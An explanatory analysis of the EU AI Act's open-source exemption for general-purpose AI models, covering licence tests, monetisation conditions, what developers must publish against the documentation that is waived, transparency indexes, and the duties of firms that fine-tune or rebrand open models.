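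The label "open-weight" does not establish whether the licence for Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4, released in late 2026, meets the exemption's conditions. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned a custom licence. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the release on 29 October. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* describes the model as "fully open-weight", but a model can fit that description whether or not its licence meets the conditions. Both of Mistral's own licences in the table fail, so a custom licence is a warning sign, though not proof, that Large 4's fails too.

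In the same announcement, Mistral AI compares Large 4 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in 2025 under the MIT licence, and GLM-5.3 would meet the exemption's licence requirement under the same terms. But a predecessor's licence is not a reliable guide to a new model's. Within a year, Moonshot went from a licence for K2 that debatably qualified to one for K3 that clearly does not.

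Some of these models are large enough that they may count as posing systemic risk, in which case even an MIT licence wouldn't help.

### How the Open Source Initiative's definition differs

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also has four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system. It has "study" where the Act has "access", and this explains most of the difference between the two tests. People can access, use, modify and redistribute a model with little more than its weights and instructions for running it. To study it properly, they need to know how the developer made it, so the Open Source Initiative also asks for the code and for information about the data, including where it came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where to obtain the parts that are available.

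The Open Source Initiative is also stricter about purpose. Its definition gives people the right to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and has no counterpart to paragraph 84. A RAIL licence with a few well-drafted bans could therefore qualify under the Act but not count as open source by the Initiative's standard. The Act is stricter about payment, because the exemption depends on giving the model away, while open-source developers have always been free to sell copies of their work.

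Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, so the model easily passes the Act's licence test. But it falls well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition, judging by the European Open Source AI Index's entry, *Mistral Large 3* (2026). According to the entry, Mistral has released no information about the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning, no training code and no technical paper, and the model card mostly explains how to run the model.

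Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers, nevertheless calls it "fully open" and advertises "reproducible results". Customers may well be able to reproduce the model's outputs, but they can't reproduce its training without the code or any description of the data.

The Act's lower standard has a practical justification. An exemption on the Open Source Initiative's terms would mostly help non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, some of which may not need one. If lawmakers wanted to encourage companies to release weights, they had to exempt the kinds of releases companies are willing to make. But the law now calls some releases "free and open-source" that many open-source developers wouldn't describe that way.

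### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a developer presents a model as open but withholds permissions or materials that openness normally involves. They worry that the AI Act adds a legal benefit to a practice that previously brought only good publicity.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives using the open-source exemption while keeping key details secret as one example of "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper includes a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense for the firm. It compares this example with Japan's use of the research exception in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year.

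The comparison shows only that the strategy is plausible, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was still little evidence of avoision under the AI Act. The financial motive may also be weaker than it first appears. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance, but the exemption removes only part of a model developer's duties. For a company that spends tens of millions on training a model, the saving is probably too small to determine how it releases the model.

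The paper also appeared in June 2025, a month before the guidelines, and the main reply to the criticism is that the guidelines narrowed the gap. The Act alone gave a developer with a licence like Llama's some room to argue that the licence allowed practically everyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The consultation document of April 2025 covered the conditions for the exemption in a subsection, 3.3.2, as the think tank Open Future noted at the time. In July the Commission gave them their own section, which defines each right and lists disqualifying terms that cover most of the restrictive licences then in use. A developer can still call such a licence open source in its marketing, but this no longer helps it with the AI Office.

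Some developers have since become more careful with the term "open source". Willison credits Moonshot with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source, and Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "fully open-weights". The guidelines may have contributed to this. But users had been criticising loose claims about openness for years, and both companies had plenty of other reasons to avoid arguing about definitions.

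The reply is much weaker on withheld data and code, because the Commission can't use guidelines to add a condition that Article 53(2) lacks. Whether a release like Mistral Large 3 counts as open-washing depends on whose definition of open source one accepts, but it would fail the Act's test only if lawmakers changed the Act.

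## When making money from a model ends the exemption

A developer can lose the exemption because of how it makes money from a model, even if the model's licence meets every requirement. For example, Mistral Small 4 is released under Apache 2.0, but on the European Commission's reading, Mistral AI would lose the exemption for it if people had to buy a support contract before they could download the weights. The condition on making money comes from recital 103 of the Act, and the Commission explains its approach in paragraphs 85 to 89 of its guidelines.

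### What counts as monetisation

Under Recital 103 of the Act, AI components, including general-purpose models, don't get the open-source exceptions if they are provided "against a price or otherwise monetised". Selling related technical support or other services counts as monetisation, and so do some uses of personal data. Posting a component on an open repository does not count by itself.

During the negotiations, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and other organisations asked lawmakers to clarify that sharing components in public repositories would not subject developers to any of the Act's requirements. Lawmakers didn't go that far, and even an exempt company still has some duties.

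The guidelines list four arrangements that end the exemption:

- dual licensing or something comparable, with free academic use but a charge for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- paid support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible
- a requirement to buy support, training or maintenance in order to get the model
- hosting only on the provider's own platform, where people have to pay or see paid advertisements

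Mistral AI, for example, dual-licenses Ministral 8B and Pixtral Large. Its *Model weights* page lists both under a research licence, and the company asks anyone who wants a commercial licence to contact it. These models would fail the licence test even if Mistral didn't offer commercial licences.

Software companies have long used a different kind of dual licensing. Anyone may use the program commercially for free under a share-alike licence, and a company that doesn't want to share its changes can pay for other terms. Since nobody has to pay just to use it commercially, a model released this way probably keeps the exemption, though the Commission's wording leaves some doubt.

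Developers can sell optional services without losing the exemption, as long as those services don't affect anyone's free use of the model. The Commission's examples include support, update systems, plug-ins and premium versions with advanced features.

The Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money. A developer loses the exemption if people must provide personal data to obtain, use, modify or distribute its model, unless it processes the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from doing so.

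The guidelines are more lenient than the recital on paid services and stricter on data:

| Arrangement | Recital 103, read literally | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the model | Monetised | Monetised |
| Support that people must buy to get the model | Monetised | Monetised |
| Optional paid support or hosting | Monetised | Not monetised |
| Compulsory personal data, used for marketing | Monetised | Monetised |
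| Compulsory personal data, used only for compatibility | Not monetised | Monetised |
| Compulsory personal data, used only for security | Not monetised | Not monetised |
| Free download from an open repository | Not monetised | Not monetised |

A literal reading of the recital would deny the exemption to most companies that release open weights, because most of them sell some related service. This is presumably why the Commission's guidelines read it more narrowly. The Commission's reason for tightening the rule on data is less clear. The guidelines deny the exemption to a developer that collects contact details only to warn people about incompatible updates. The recital would allow it, so the developer would have a good argument in court.

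Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation. The EU usually defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most EUR 2 million. Both parties must be that small, so the exception doesn't cover a microenterprise that sells compulsory support to a hospital. The licence must also still give everyone free access and use, so the exception will probably preserve the exemption for very few general-purpose models.

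### Whether the Act contains this condition

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set conditions for the licence and for what the provider publishes, but they don't mention money. Neither does the European Commission's text of recital 104 where it describes the exemption for general-purpose models.

Guides for practitioners differ on whether non-monetisation is a separate condition of the exemption. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) lists it as one of three conditions, and attributes all three to Article 53(2) and the guidelines together. Slaughter and May list only two conditions, an open-source model and no systemic risk, and mention payment only when they explain what access means.

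The first argument against the condition is that lawmakers set out the exemption's conditions in two articles and did not mention money in either. The European Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble cannot justify derogating from its provisions. Relying on the preamble to withdraw the exemption from a provider that meets every condition in Article 53(2) looks much like such a derogation.

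In software licensing, "free" refers to freedom, not price, so the word doesn't settle whether making money from a model ends the exemption. The transparency argument for the exemption doesn't support the Commission's position either, because published weights reveal just as much when the download page carries advertising. A provider facing a fine for missing documentation could also argue that the law must state clearly who has to write it.

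The Commission's best argument is that recital 103 expressly mentions general-purpose models. The recital denies "the exceptions" to monetised components, so anyone who reads the articles literally has to explain which exceptions those are for a general-purpose model. They can't be the relief for component suppliers in Article 25(4), which excludes general-purpose models, as the Commission's *Recital 89* page confirms. Article 2(12) concerns finished systems, so only Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remain. The Act also doesn't define "free and open-source licence", and courts may use recitals to interpret unclear terms and usually read exceptions narrowly.

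The weakness in this argument is that the unclear term concerns the licence, while the recital concerns how the developer provides the model. Apache 2.0 is the same licence whether or not advertisements appear next to the download button. A provider that meets both written conditions therefore probably has the better case, but the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on the question, and the provider would be taking a risk if it planned a release on the assumption that it would win.

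The articles already rule out the exemption in most of the Commission's scenarios, which limits the number of releases the dispute affects. Charging for commercial use fails the licence test. If people have to buy a subscription or a support contract to get the weights, the provider has hardly made them publicly available. The recital matters mainly when the licence passes the licence test but people must view advertisements or hand over personal data to download the weights.

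### Commercial activity without monetisation

Chapter V covers only those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, and the exemption is available only to those who don't monetise the model. If commercial activity meant making money from the model, nobody could qualify for the exemption.

Commercial activity refers to the setting in which someone supplies the model, while monetisation refers to what people must give in return for it. Hugging Face quotes the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". Whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count as commercial activity.

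A student who posts a model as a hobby is therefore probably not covered at all. A company that gives away a model to attract cloud customers can be exempt, because it acts commercially without monetising the model. If the same company gave the weights only to paying subscribers, it would have all the first-tier duties.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it, according to the European Commission. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes a December 2023 draft in which the signs of commercial activity include charging a price, charging more for support than it costs to provide, and offering a platform for selling other services. Recital 103 of the AI Act has a similar list, but there it determines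 who loses the exemption.

Hugging Face suggests that the AI Act might follow the Cyber Resilience Act's approach. It can't do so fully while the exemption has its monetisation condition, which excludes open models that earn money. If open models that earn nothing fell outside Chapter V, the exemption would cover no models at all, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

A court could avoid this by dropping the monetisation condition and extending the exemption to openly licensed models that earn money. But a large company could then give away a model without a copyright policy or a training summary, even though lawmakers deliberately kept those duties for open releases.

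### A paid API next to free weights

Many companies that publish a model's weights also sell access to the model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Mistral AI does this with Mistral Small 4, which *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Anyone can run the weights without paying Mistral, so the API is an optional service and the Commission would not treat it as monetisation.

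The recital's literal wording suggests that Mistral would lose the exemption, because an API is a paid service related to the model. But Mistral would lose it on this ground only if a court both treated the recital as a condition and read it more strictly than the Commission does.

An API is less clearly optional when hardly anyone can run the model themselves. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model's standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most teams will have to rent access. This shouldn't matter under a licence like Apache 2.0, because any cloud company may then host the model and compete with the developer.

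Large 4's licence doesn't allow that. Cornelißen reports that any company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate licence from Mistral for all commercial use of Large 4, whatever its revenue. The model therefore fails the licence test, as Kimi K3 and Ergo do. If Mistral charges for those licences, the arrangement also looks a lot like the Commission's dual-licensing scenario.

### An API preview before the weights

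Large 4 also shows a timing problem that would arise even with a perfect licence, because Mistral AI charged for access before it released the weights. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a preview through the API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Its *Mistral Large 4* page gives list prices of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, which the company had cut by half. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found on 9 October that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

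The Commission considers a model placed on the market when it first becomes available through an API, so Mistral's duties began on 6 October. The exemption could not apply then, because Mistral had published neither the weights nor a licence. The same would have been true of a free preview.

If Mistral had then released the weights of Large 4 under Apache 2.0, the model would have been closed at first and open later. It would still count as a single model under the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, even though Mistral trained it for three more weeks between the preview and the release. The guidelines don't address whether such a model can become exempt.

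A model first offered as a preview can probably qualify for the exemption once its weights are public under an open licence. Article 53(2) covers models that "are released" under such a licence and whose weights "are made publicly available", and it doesn't require this from the first day. The reasons for the exemption also apply as soon as the weights are public. But the developer would still have had the documentation duties for the first 23 days, so the exemption would save it only the work of updating the documentation. A US developer would also have needed to appoint an authorised representative before opening the preview to EU customers, though it could presumably end the appointment later.

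A developer that wants to be exempt from the start has to publish the weights on the day it opens the API, or keep the preview out of the EU. Limiting the preview to a few partners isn't enough, because under paragraph 57 a model is on the market once its developer first supplies it to a company in the EU that builds on it.

A developer's own use of a model can bring the model under the Act if that use is essential to a service the developer sells to others. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. A company that runs its chatbot on a new model for a month before publishing the weights would not qualify for the open-source exemption during that month.

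### Download forms and email addresses

Some developers require a name and email address to download a model. Whether this ends the exemption depends on what the developer does with the data. If it sends marketing emails or passes the addresses to its sales team, the Commission would treat the requirement as monetisation. An optional newsletter box next to an open download link does not end the exemption, because people can download the model without signing up.

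Identity checks done for safety are harder to classify. Paragraph 79 lets developers verify users, but paragraph 87 accepts the processing of personal data only for "the security of the model". Checks meant to stop criminals from using a model protect the public more than the model, so paragraph 87 may not cover them. The Commission probably didn't intend to allow these checks in one paragraph and penalise them in another, so a developer that uses the data only for the checks and deletes it once it is no longer needed should be reasonably safe from losing the exemption.

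Under a literal reading of paragraph 87, every download could count as monetisation, which the Commission can hardly have intended. A web server has to process a visitor's IP address to deliver any file, and IP addresses can be personal data under EU law.

### Premium versions and cloud deals

A developer may publish an open version of a model and sell a better one without the open version losing its exemption, because paragraph 88 lists premium versions among the permitted services.

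It is less clear whether the premium version needs documentation. If it comes from a separate main training run, it is a different model and its developer has all the usual duties. If both versions come from the same run, the guidelines treat them as one model, with some of its weights public and others secret. It makes sense to read the exemption as covering only what the developer has published, because otherwise a company could release a weak early version and avoid documenting the strong one it sells.

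Some cloud companies that host open models may share the revenue with the developer. Apache 2.0 lets a cloud company host a model without paying anyone, so any payment is for something else, such as technical help or a marketing partnership. These services are optional, so the developer keeps the exemption. If the licence makes payment a condition of hosting, the model fails both the licence test and the monetisation condition. A cloud company might also pay to get the weights a few weeks before everyone else. The developer would then have placed the model on the market before publishing the weights, and would have to meet the documentation requirements for those weeks.

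## What must be published, and whether it replaces the waived documentation

To be exempt, a developer that releases its model free of charge under an open licence must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Recital 102 treats such a release as transparent enough to justify waiving the documentation. The release is reasonably transparent about the model's structure and how to run it, but not about how the developer trained and tested it.

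### The publication condition

The European Commission explains the condition in paragraphs 90 to 92 of its guidelines. Under paragraph 91, the material must be clear and specific enough, and in a suitable format, for people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A developer would probably fail this test if its published weights could be read only by its own software, even if they were licensed under Apache 2.0.

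The Commission expects the information on usage to cover:

- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's capabilities
- its limitations
- what a company needs to build it into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, with suitable settings for the intended uses where relevant

The guidelines add no detail on architecture. Developers usually publish it in a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers, and in the code that runs the model.

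Developers have to state what the model can do, but they don't have to publish the evaluation results behind that statement, the training data or the training code. The required information doesn't all have to be in a model card, the page that normally accompanies a model on Hugging Face. A public documentation site would also be acceptable.

It is unclear how much a developer must disclose about a model's limitations. The warning "may produce inaccurate or harmful content" applies to every language model, so it hardly helps anyone decide how to use a particular one. The AI Office could reasonably reject it as too vague under paragraph 91, but the guidelines give no example of an adequate description.

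Both waived provisions also require developers to keep their documentation up to date, a duty Article 53(2) does not include. If users discover a serious weakness a year after release, an exempt developer has no clear obligation to add it to the model card.

### What the waived documents would contain

*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation for the authorities, who must keep it confidential. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the document for companies that build products on the model. Neither document has to be made public, so the exemption deprives regulators and these companies, but not the public, of documents they would otherwise have seen.

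This table compares the main items with a typical open release:

| Item | Required by | In a typical open release? | Effect of the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Both annexes | Yes | Redundant |
| Types and format of input and output | Both annexes | Yes | Redundant |
| Licence, release date and distribution | Both annexes | Yes, on the download page | Redundant |
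| Technical means of integration | Both annexes | Yes | Redundant |
| Maximum input size and software versions | Annex XII | Usually | Mostly redundant |
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Both annexes | Varies | Partly lost |
| Training methods, and reasons for design choices | Annex XI | Only if the developer writes a technical report | Often lost |
| Origin and curation of the data | Both annexes | In outline at best | Mostly lost |
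| Amount of data, and checks for bias | Annex XI | Amount sometimes, checks rarely | Mostly lost |
| Training compute and training time | Annex XI | Sometimes | Often lost |
| Energy consumption | Annex XI | Rarely | Lost |
| Testing process and evaluation results | Article 53(1)(a) | Headline scores, usually | Partly lost |

The losses may be smaller than the table suggests, because the waived documents might contain little detail. Annex XI applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer's file might be short. Article 53(1)(a) requires evaluation results, but the part of the annex that covers all providers doesn't list them, and only providers of systemic-risk models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail. Providers may also protect trade secrets in the information they give companies under Annex XII, so a company that asks how a developer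 filtered its data might get only a vague answer.

Lawmakers kept the copyright duties because an open release may reveal little about the training data. That reasoning also applies to the data items in Annex XI, which cover how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned its data and how it looked for biases, so it is hard to reconcile with the decision to waive them. The public training summary supplies some of this information, but lawmakers kept it mainly for copyright reasons. A company building recruitment software has other questions, such as whether the developer checked the data for bias against women.

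Recital 101 explains that documentation is required because companies need a good understanding of a model to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations. An open release serves the first need well but the second less well. Recital 102 states that open models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency", which reads more like a presumption than a finding. A provider that publishes the three required items benefits from that presumption, however little else it discloses.

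### What developers of open models disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on particular companies. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for whether the company discloses a specific fact about its flagship model or its practices. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

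Five of the 13 had released the weights of their flagship model. Their results in four categories, as percentages of the available points, were:

| Developer and model | Model information | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 92 | 0 | 22 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 75 | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75 | 33 | 20 | 22 |
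| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 75 | 17 | 20 | 11 |

"Model information" covers a model's architecture, the other models it derives from, and the time and compute needed to run it. All five did well here, while six of the eight companies with closed models scored zero. "Data properties" covers the amount of data, its languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can obtain or recreate it. Four of the five scored 20% or less on this category.

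This is close to what one would expect from the table of annex items. Developers who publish weights also disclose the architecture, since nobody could use the weights without it. They have no practical reason to describe their data or compute, and most don't. Overall, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues call these last three arguably the most prominent developers of open models, so the low average applies to the releases that most people use.

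The sample is small and includes models that wouldn't be exempt, such as Llama 4, whose licence would fail the Commission's test. The companies chose their flagship models in May 2025, before Chapter V applied, so the scores show what developers disclose voluntarily. That is the right measure here because the exemption lets developers choose whether to publish most of these items.

Companies that disclose information voluntarily can stop doing so. In 2024 AI21 Labs told the researchers that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kWh of electricity, both of which Annex XI calls for. In 2025 it disclosed neither. The average score across all companies fell from 58 to about 41 over the same period, though stricter and partly new indicators explain some of the drop.

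The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, covers about 120 models and uses 14 criteria. The Act's publication condition corresponds to only a few of these, mainly those on weights and basic documentation. Other criteria concern training data, training code, scientific papers and datasheets (structured descriptions of a dataset). The list appears to run from most to least open, with YuLan-Mini from a Chinese university, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and the Allen Institute's OLMo near the top. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen are in the lower half.

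IBM's Granite is also in the lower half, below DeepSeek-R1, despite its near-perfect score in the other index. The two indexes assessed different versions of Granite and measure different things. Wan and colleagues give credit for disclosing information about a model, and IBM wrote them a detailed report. The European index puts more weight on releasing the materials themselves. Wan and colleagues' approach is closer to what the exemption waives, because Annexes XI and XII require descriptions.

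The European index's entries for individual models also need to be read with care. Several evidence links in the Mistral Large 3 entry lead to pages about Mistral 7B, a much older model. The entry's low assessment is probably still right, because the index's editors reached a similar overall view when the model came out. Their *News overview* says the Mistral 3 family "fails to set a new standard for openness".

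Companies can publish much more than they must. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, scores models for openness and gives the OLMo family 89, the highest score when the ranking launched. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 gets 67, because Nvidia released training datasets and long technical reports with it. Nvidia sells the chips that others train models on, so it has less to lose from sharing its methods than a company that makes its money from its models.

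### Model cards on Hugging Face

Studies of Hugging Face cover many more models in less depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, 85% stated a licence and 21% had an acceptable use policy. The 15% without a stated licence would have trouble meeting the exemption's first condition, on licensing.

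Three-quarters of the models had safety-related information, but this count is generous because the researchers searched the cards for safety keywords, and a single general warning could qualify. They found that safety sections often relied on broad disclaimers and didn't explain what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. How well a model was documented depended mostly on which company had made it and had almost no relationship with how often people downloaded it, which suggests that users aren't putting much pressure on developers to improve documentation.

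*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched for references to the Act itself in about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards for models, datasets and demo applications. The cards were collected in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long. Many of these statements claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users without explaining how anyone had complied.

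The 0.033% figure doesn't measure compliance. Most uploads are probably hobby projects, narrow models or small modifications that Chapter V doesn't cover. The Act also doesn't require exempt providers to declare that they are exempt, and a card can contain everything in paragraph 92 without mentioning the Act. The same study's finding that about a third of model repositories had no card is more informative, because the developer of any general-purpose model among them would have to publish the usage information elsewhere to qualify for the exemption.

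Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers stay silent because they assume, often wrongly, that the exemption covers them. This is plausible but untested, since the study didn't ask developers. The rule is easy to misread, and the paper itself at one point lists information about training among the things an exempt developer must publish, though Article 53(2) doesn't require it.

### Testing the weights instead

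Supporters of the exemption can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that anyone with the weights can test the model, whereas a document contains only what the developer chose to report. The developer's own results are often impossible to check. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

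A company that wants to use an open model to sort CVs can test it for bias itself, which is more useful to the company than a paragraph on bias in the developer's documentation. It can give the model thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and measure whether the ratings differ. It can repeat the test after fine-tuning, on the exact version it will sell, and nobody can change that version without its knowledge. It could run the same comparison on a closed model through an API, but it couldn't examine the model's internal workings, and the developer might replace the model a month later.

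For evaluation results and limitations, access to the weights may well be better than the document it replaces. Many limitations only show up when people try a model on their own work. With the weights, a university that distrusts a developer's claims can also check them without asking permission.

Testing is expensive, though. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, loading it takes 675 gigabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Every company that builds on the model also has to repeat work that the developer has probably done already, whereas copying a written report would cost almost nothing.

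And some of what Annex XI asks for can't be recovered by testing at all, or only in part.

If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with test data. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but they can't work out how far to discount the scores the developer has already published.

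Developers often train a new model partly on the output of another. Chae and colleagues call the result "hidden heritage": people who build on the new model can't tell whether its behaviors, such as what it refuses to do, came from the source model. If someone later finds a flaw in the source model, these people won't know whether the new model has it too.

**Compute and energy.** Outsiders can roughly estimate compute only where a developer publishes the amount of training data, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta do. Of these four, only IBM also publishes its compute. Energy use is harder to estimate because it also depends on the chips and the data centre.

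**Data curation and design choices.** A tester can find that a model is bad at Finnish without learning whether the developer had too little Finnish text or filtered it out by mistake. The cause matters to someone deciding whether more training would fix the problem. Curation can also account for much of a model's cost. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

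## Who carries the duties when an open model is modified or built into a product

Several people and companies often work on an open model before anyone relies on it. For example, a developer trains it and uploads it to Hugging Face, a volunteer compresses it to fit on a laptop, a small firm fine-tunes it on legal texts, and another company sells the result as part of a contract-review tool. The duties in Chapter V apply only to the provider, which most of those in this chain are not.

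### Hosts, copies and new names

Hugging Face is not the provider of the models on its site, because it only stores what others upload. Volunteers who re-upload someone else's weights aren't providers either. They didn't develop the model, and only the first supply in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The same should hold for a cloud company that rents out access to an open model after the developer has released it.

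The rules are less clear if the cloud company renames the model. Under Article 25(1)(a), anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes its provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would extend this rule to general-purpose models by analogy. On their view, a firm called Prompt Company that offers its staff an open model as "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but could avoid this by using a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT".

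A company that puts its own name on an open model without changing the weights probably doesn't take on the provider's duties. The Act does make a company the provider if it puts its name on an existing system, but only when that system is high-risk. For models, the definition of a provider requires developing the model as well as naming it.

### The one-third rule

Recital 97 states that people may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but no article specifies how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

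This applies only to those other than the original developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's draft also treated a developer's changes to its own model as a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final version dropped this rule, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, so further training by the original developer never creates a new model.

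For a dense model, the compute threshold is in effect a limit on training data. Training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so a modifier that leaves the number of parameters unchanged reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means another 5 trillion. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, takes about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

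The Commission gives a similar reason for making the threshold relative. Training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so an absolute threshold would catch fairly light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

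Modifiers may not know the original compute, which exempt developers don't have to disclose. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other:

| Training compute of the base model | Systemic risk? | Bar if the modifier knows the figure | Fallback bar |
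|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 9 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is much stricter. For the 30-billion-parameter model in the first row, the threshold drops from 5 trillion tokens to about 185 billion. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore makes things harder for anyone who wants to do substantial further training on its model. Many modifiers can avoid the fallback by estimating the original model's training compute, because they can count the parameters themselves and need only the number of training tokens.

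For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A modifier can therefore leave out the possibly large amount of compute it used to generate synthetic training data.

### Adding up several modifications

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a firm must add up modifications it makes over time. It advises firms to keep a running total, which seems sensible, since otherwise a firm could split one large training run into four and never become a provider. The guidelines also don't address successive modifications by different firms. If three unrelated firms each add 20% to the same model, the last version could differ greatly from the original even though none of them crossed the threshold.

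A related gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If fine-tuning counts towards the 10^25 threshold, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers likely, the modified model should be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But the second firm used less than the 3 × 10^24 needed to become a provider, and the first firm played no part in the change. The same can happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

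Under the Commission's consultation draft, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if the combined compute of the original model and the modification first crossed 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines contain no such rule. The Commission could still argue that crossing the threshold is a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But a modifier would have had little warning.

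### What a new provider owes

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model is responsible only for their own changes. Their documentation has to cover the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary have to cover the data they added. If they are based outside the EU, they also need an authorised representative.

A firm that modifies an open model can claim the open-source exemption if the modified model itself meets the conditions, as Hugging Face explains. Suppose a US firm takes a 30-billion-parameter model released under Apache 2.0 and trains it on another 6 trillion tokens. If the firm publishes the new weights under Apache 2.0 free of charge, it only has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a training summary for the 6 trillion tokens, and cooperate with the authorities. If it keeps the new weights private and sells access, which Apache 2.0 allows, it must also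 document the modification and appoint a representative.

Even then, the documentation would be incomplete. Under Recital 109, a modifier should complement "already existing technical documentation", but the original developer was exempt and may never have written any. The firm would be selling a closed model with documentation for only 6 trillion of its 21 trillion training tokens. The public could inspect the weights of the base model but not those of the model on sale.

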